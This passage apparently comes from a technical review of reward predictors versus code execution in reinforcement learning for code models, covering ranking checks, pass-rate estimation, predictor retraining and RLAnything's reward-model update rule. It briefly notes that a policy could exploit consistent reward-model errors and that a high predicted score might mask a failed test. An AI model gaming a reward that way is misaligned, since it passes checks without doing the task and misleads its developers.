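### Checking the ranking during training

Real runs can also show whether the predictor still ranks well. The system has to run all the rollouts for a prompt to check this, because a within-prompt correlation needs several results for the same prompt. If each prompt had eight rollouts and the system ran 10% of all rollouts at random, only 19% of prompts would have at least two results.

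Checking the predictor against real execution adds few runs. Suppose each step has 128 prompts with eight rollouts each, and the system runs 100 complete groups every 50 steps. That is 800 runs, or 1.6% of the 51,200 that full execution would need over the same period. If 35 of the 100 groups have mixed results, the average correlation for an uninformative predictor would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the check would easily show whether the predictor had stopped working. Detecting a small decline would take many more groups. Masud and colleagues ask researchers to report the rank correlation between predicted and real rewards whenever both are available, and to watch for predicted reward and real accuracy diverging during training.

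Running a random sample of rollouts also lets us estimate the policy's true pass rate, and predictions make that estimate more precise. Suppose 40% of 1,000 rollouts pass and the system runs 100 of them. Without predictions, the estimated pass rate has a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. With a predictor whose average squared error is 0.1, the variance formula of Zrnic and Candès gives 3.4 points. Reaching that precision without predictions would take about 210 runs.

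A poor predictor makes this estimate less precise. If the predictor's average squared error is 0.3, the standard deviation rises to 5.4 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes how to fix this by multiplying every prediction by a weight. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and with a well-chosen weight it is at least as precise as an estimate that ignores the predictions.

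### Retraining the predictor as the policy changes

If the check shows that rankings have got worse, the executed rollouts can serve as new training data. Running 10% of 1,024 rollouts per step yields about 100 labels, or more than 25,000 in 250 steps, all for programs that the current policy writes. The rollouts to run should be chosen at random, because a predictor retrained only on its own top-ranked programs would never learn which correct programs it had ranked at the bottom.

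ExecuCritic provides the best evidence on code. Training the predictor and policy together averaged 48.3%, compared with 46.2% for training the predictor first. But that system labels every rollout, and nobody has shown how much of the benefit remains with a tenth of the labels.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, retrain a reward model alongside agents that use computers or play text games. Their reward model reads each step of an attempt and rates it +1 or −1, three times over. The step's reward combines these ratings with the final outcome, which is also +1 or −1:

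step reward = outcome + average rating

reward for a rating = step reward × rating

Suppose an attempt fails and a step in it was rated +1, +1 and −1. The step reward is −1 + 0.33 = −0.67. The two favourable ratings each get a reward of −0.67 and the unfavourable one gets +0.67, so the reward model learns to rate such steps lower. But if all three ratings were +1, the step reward is zero and the reward model learns nothing. That may be fair in a long attempt, where a good step can come before a fatal mistake. However, the method also can't correct errors that the reward model makes in every rating, and a policy could exploit those most easily.

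Retraining the reward model instead of keeping it fixed raised the policy's success rate from 51.1% to 55.6% in the text game and by 1.3 points in computer use. On these agent tasks, the retrained model's ratings alone worked better as a reward than the real outcomes, although the model had learned from those outcomes.

*RLAnything* also covers programming, but its "reward model" there writes unit tests that the system runs, so it does not replace execution. Retraining it raised the accuracy of the generated tests from 27.8% to 73.3% on LiveBench, but the policy's success rate rose by only 0.3 to 1.2 points across three benchmarks.

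### Should execution always come first?

Masud and colleagues advise choosing the reward based on what a team can verify and the resources needed to verify it. If running tests takes few resources, execution should be the main reward. If it takes many, as in repairing large projects, a team should run tests selectively and use less demanding signals for the rest. A team should replace execution with a predictor or another substitute only when execution is unavailable or unreliable, and should then check that the substitute tracks real success. They also warn against adding rewards in a way that lets a high predicted score make up for a failed test. Neither SWE-RM's hybrid nor ExecuCritic with its published settings allows this.

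This advice seems sound for ordinary programming problems with good tests, because a predictor can save little time on them. The survey covers work up to December 2025, so it leaves out CodeScaler's results. But those results weaken the case for pass/fail rewards more than the case for execution, since CodeScaler did only slightly better than a reward based on the share of tests passed.

A more serious objection is that existing tests can be poor. All the corrections in this section pull the reward towards the test results, even when those are wrong. If the suite in the first section's example lacks the −5 test, rollout 4 counts as a pass, and a random run will wrongly raise the predictor's sensible score of 0.4 to 1. Requiring execution can also exclude projects that nobody has managed to build, which Dockerless can use.

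Selective execution can partly address the problem of poor tests. A team that runs only a tenth of its rollouts can use a test suite that takes ten times as long per rollout without increasing total sandbox time. Results from a thorough suite for a few programs, with predictions for the rest, may be more useful than results from a weak one for every program.
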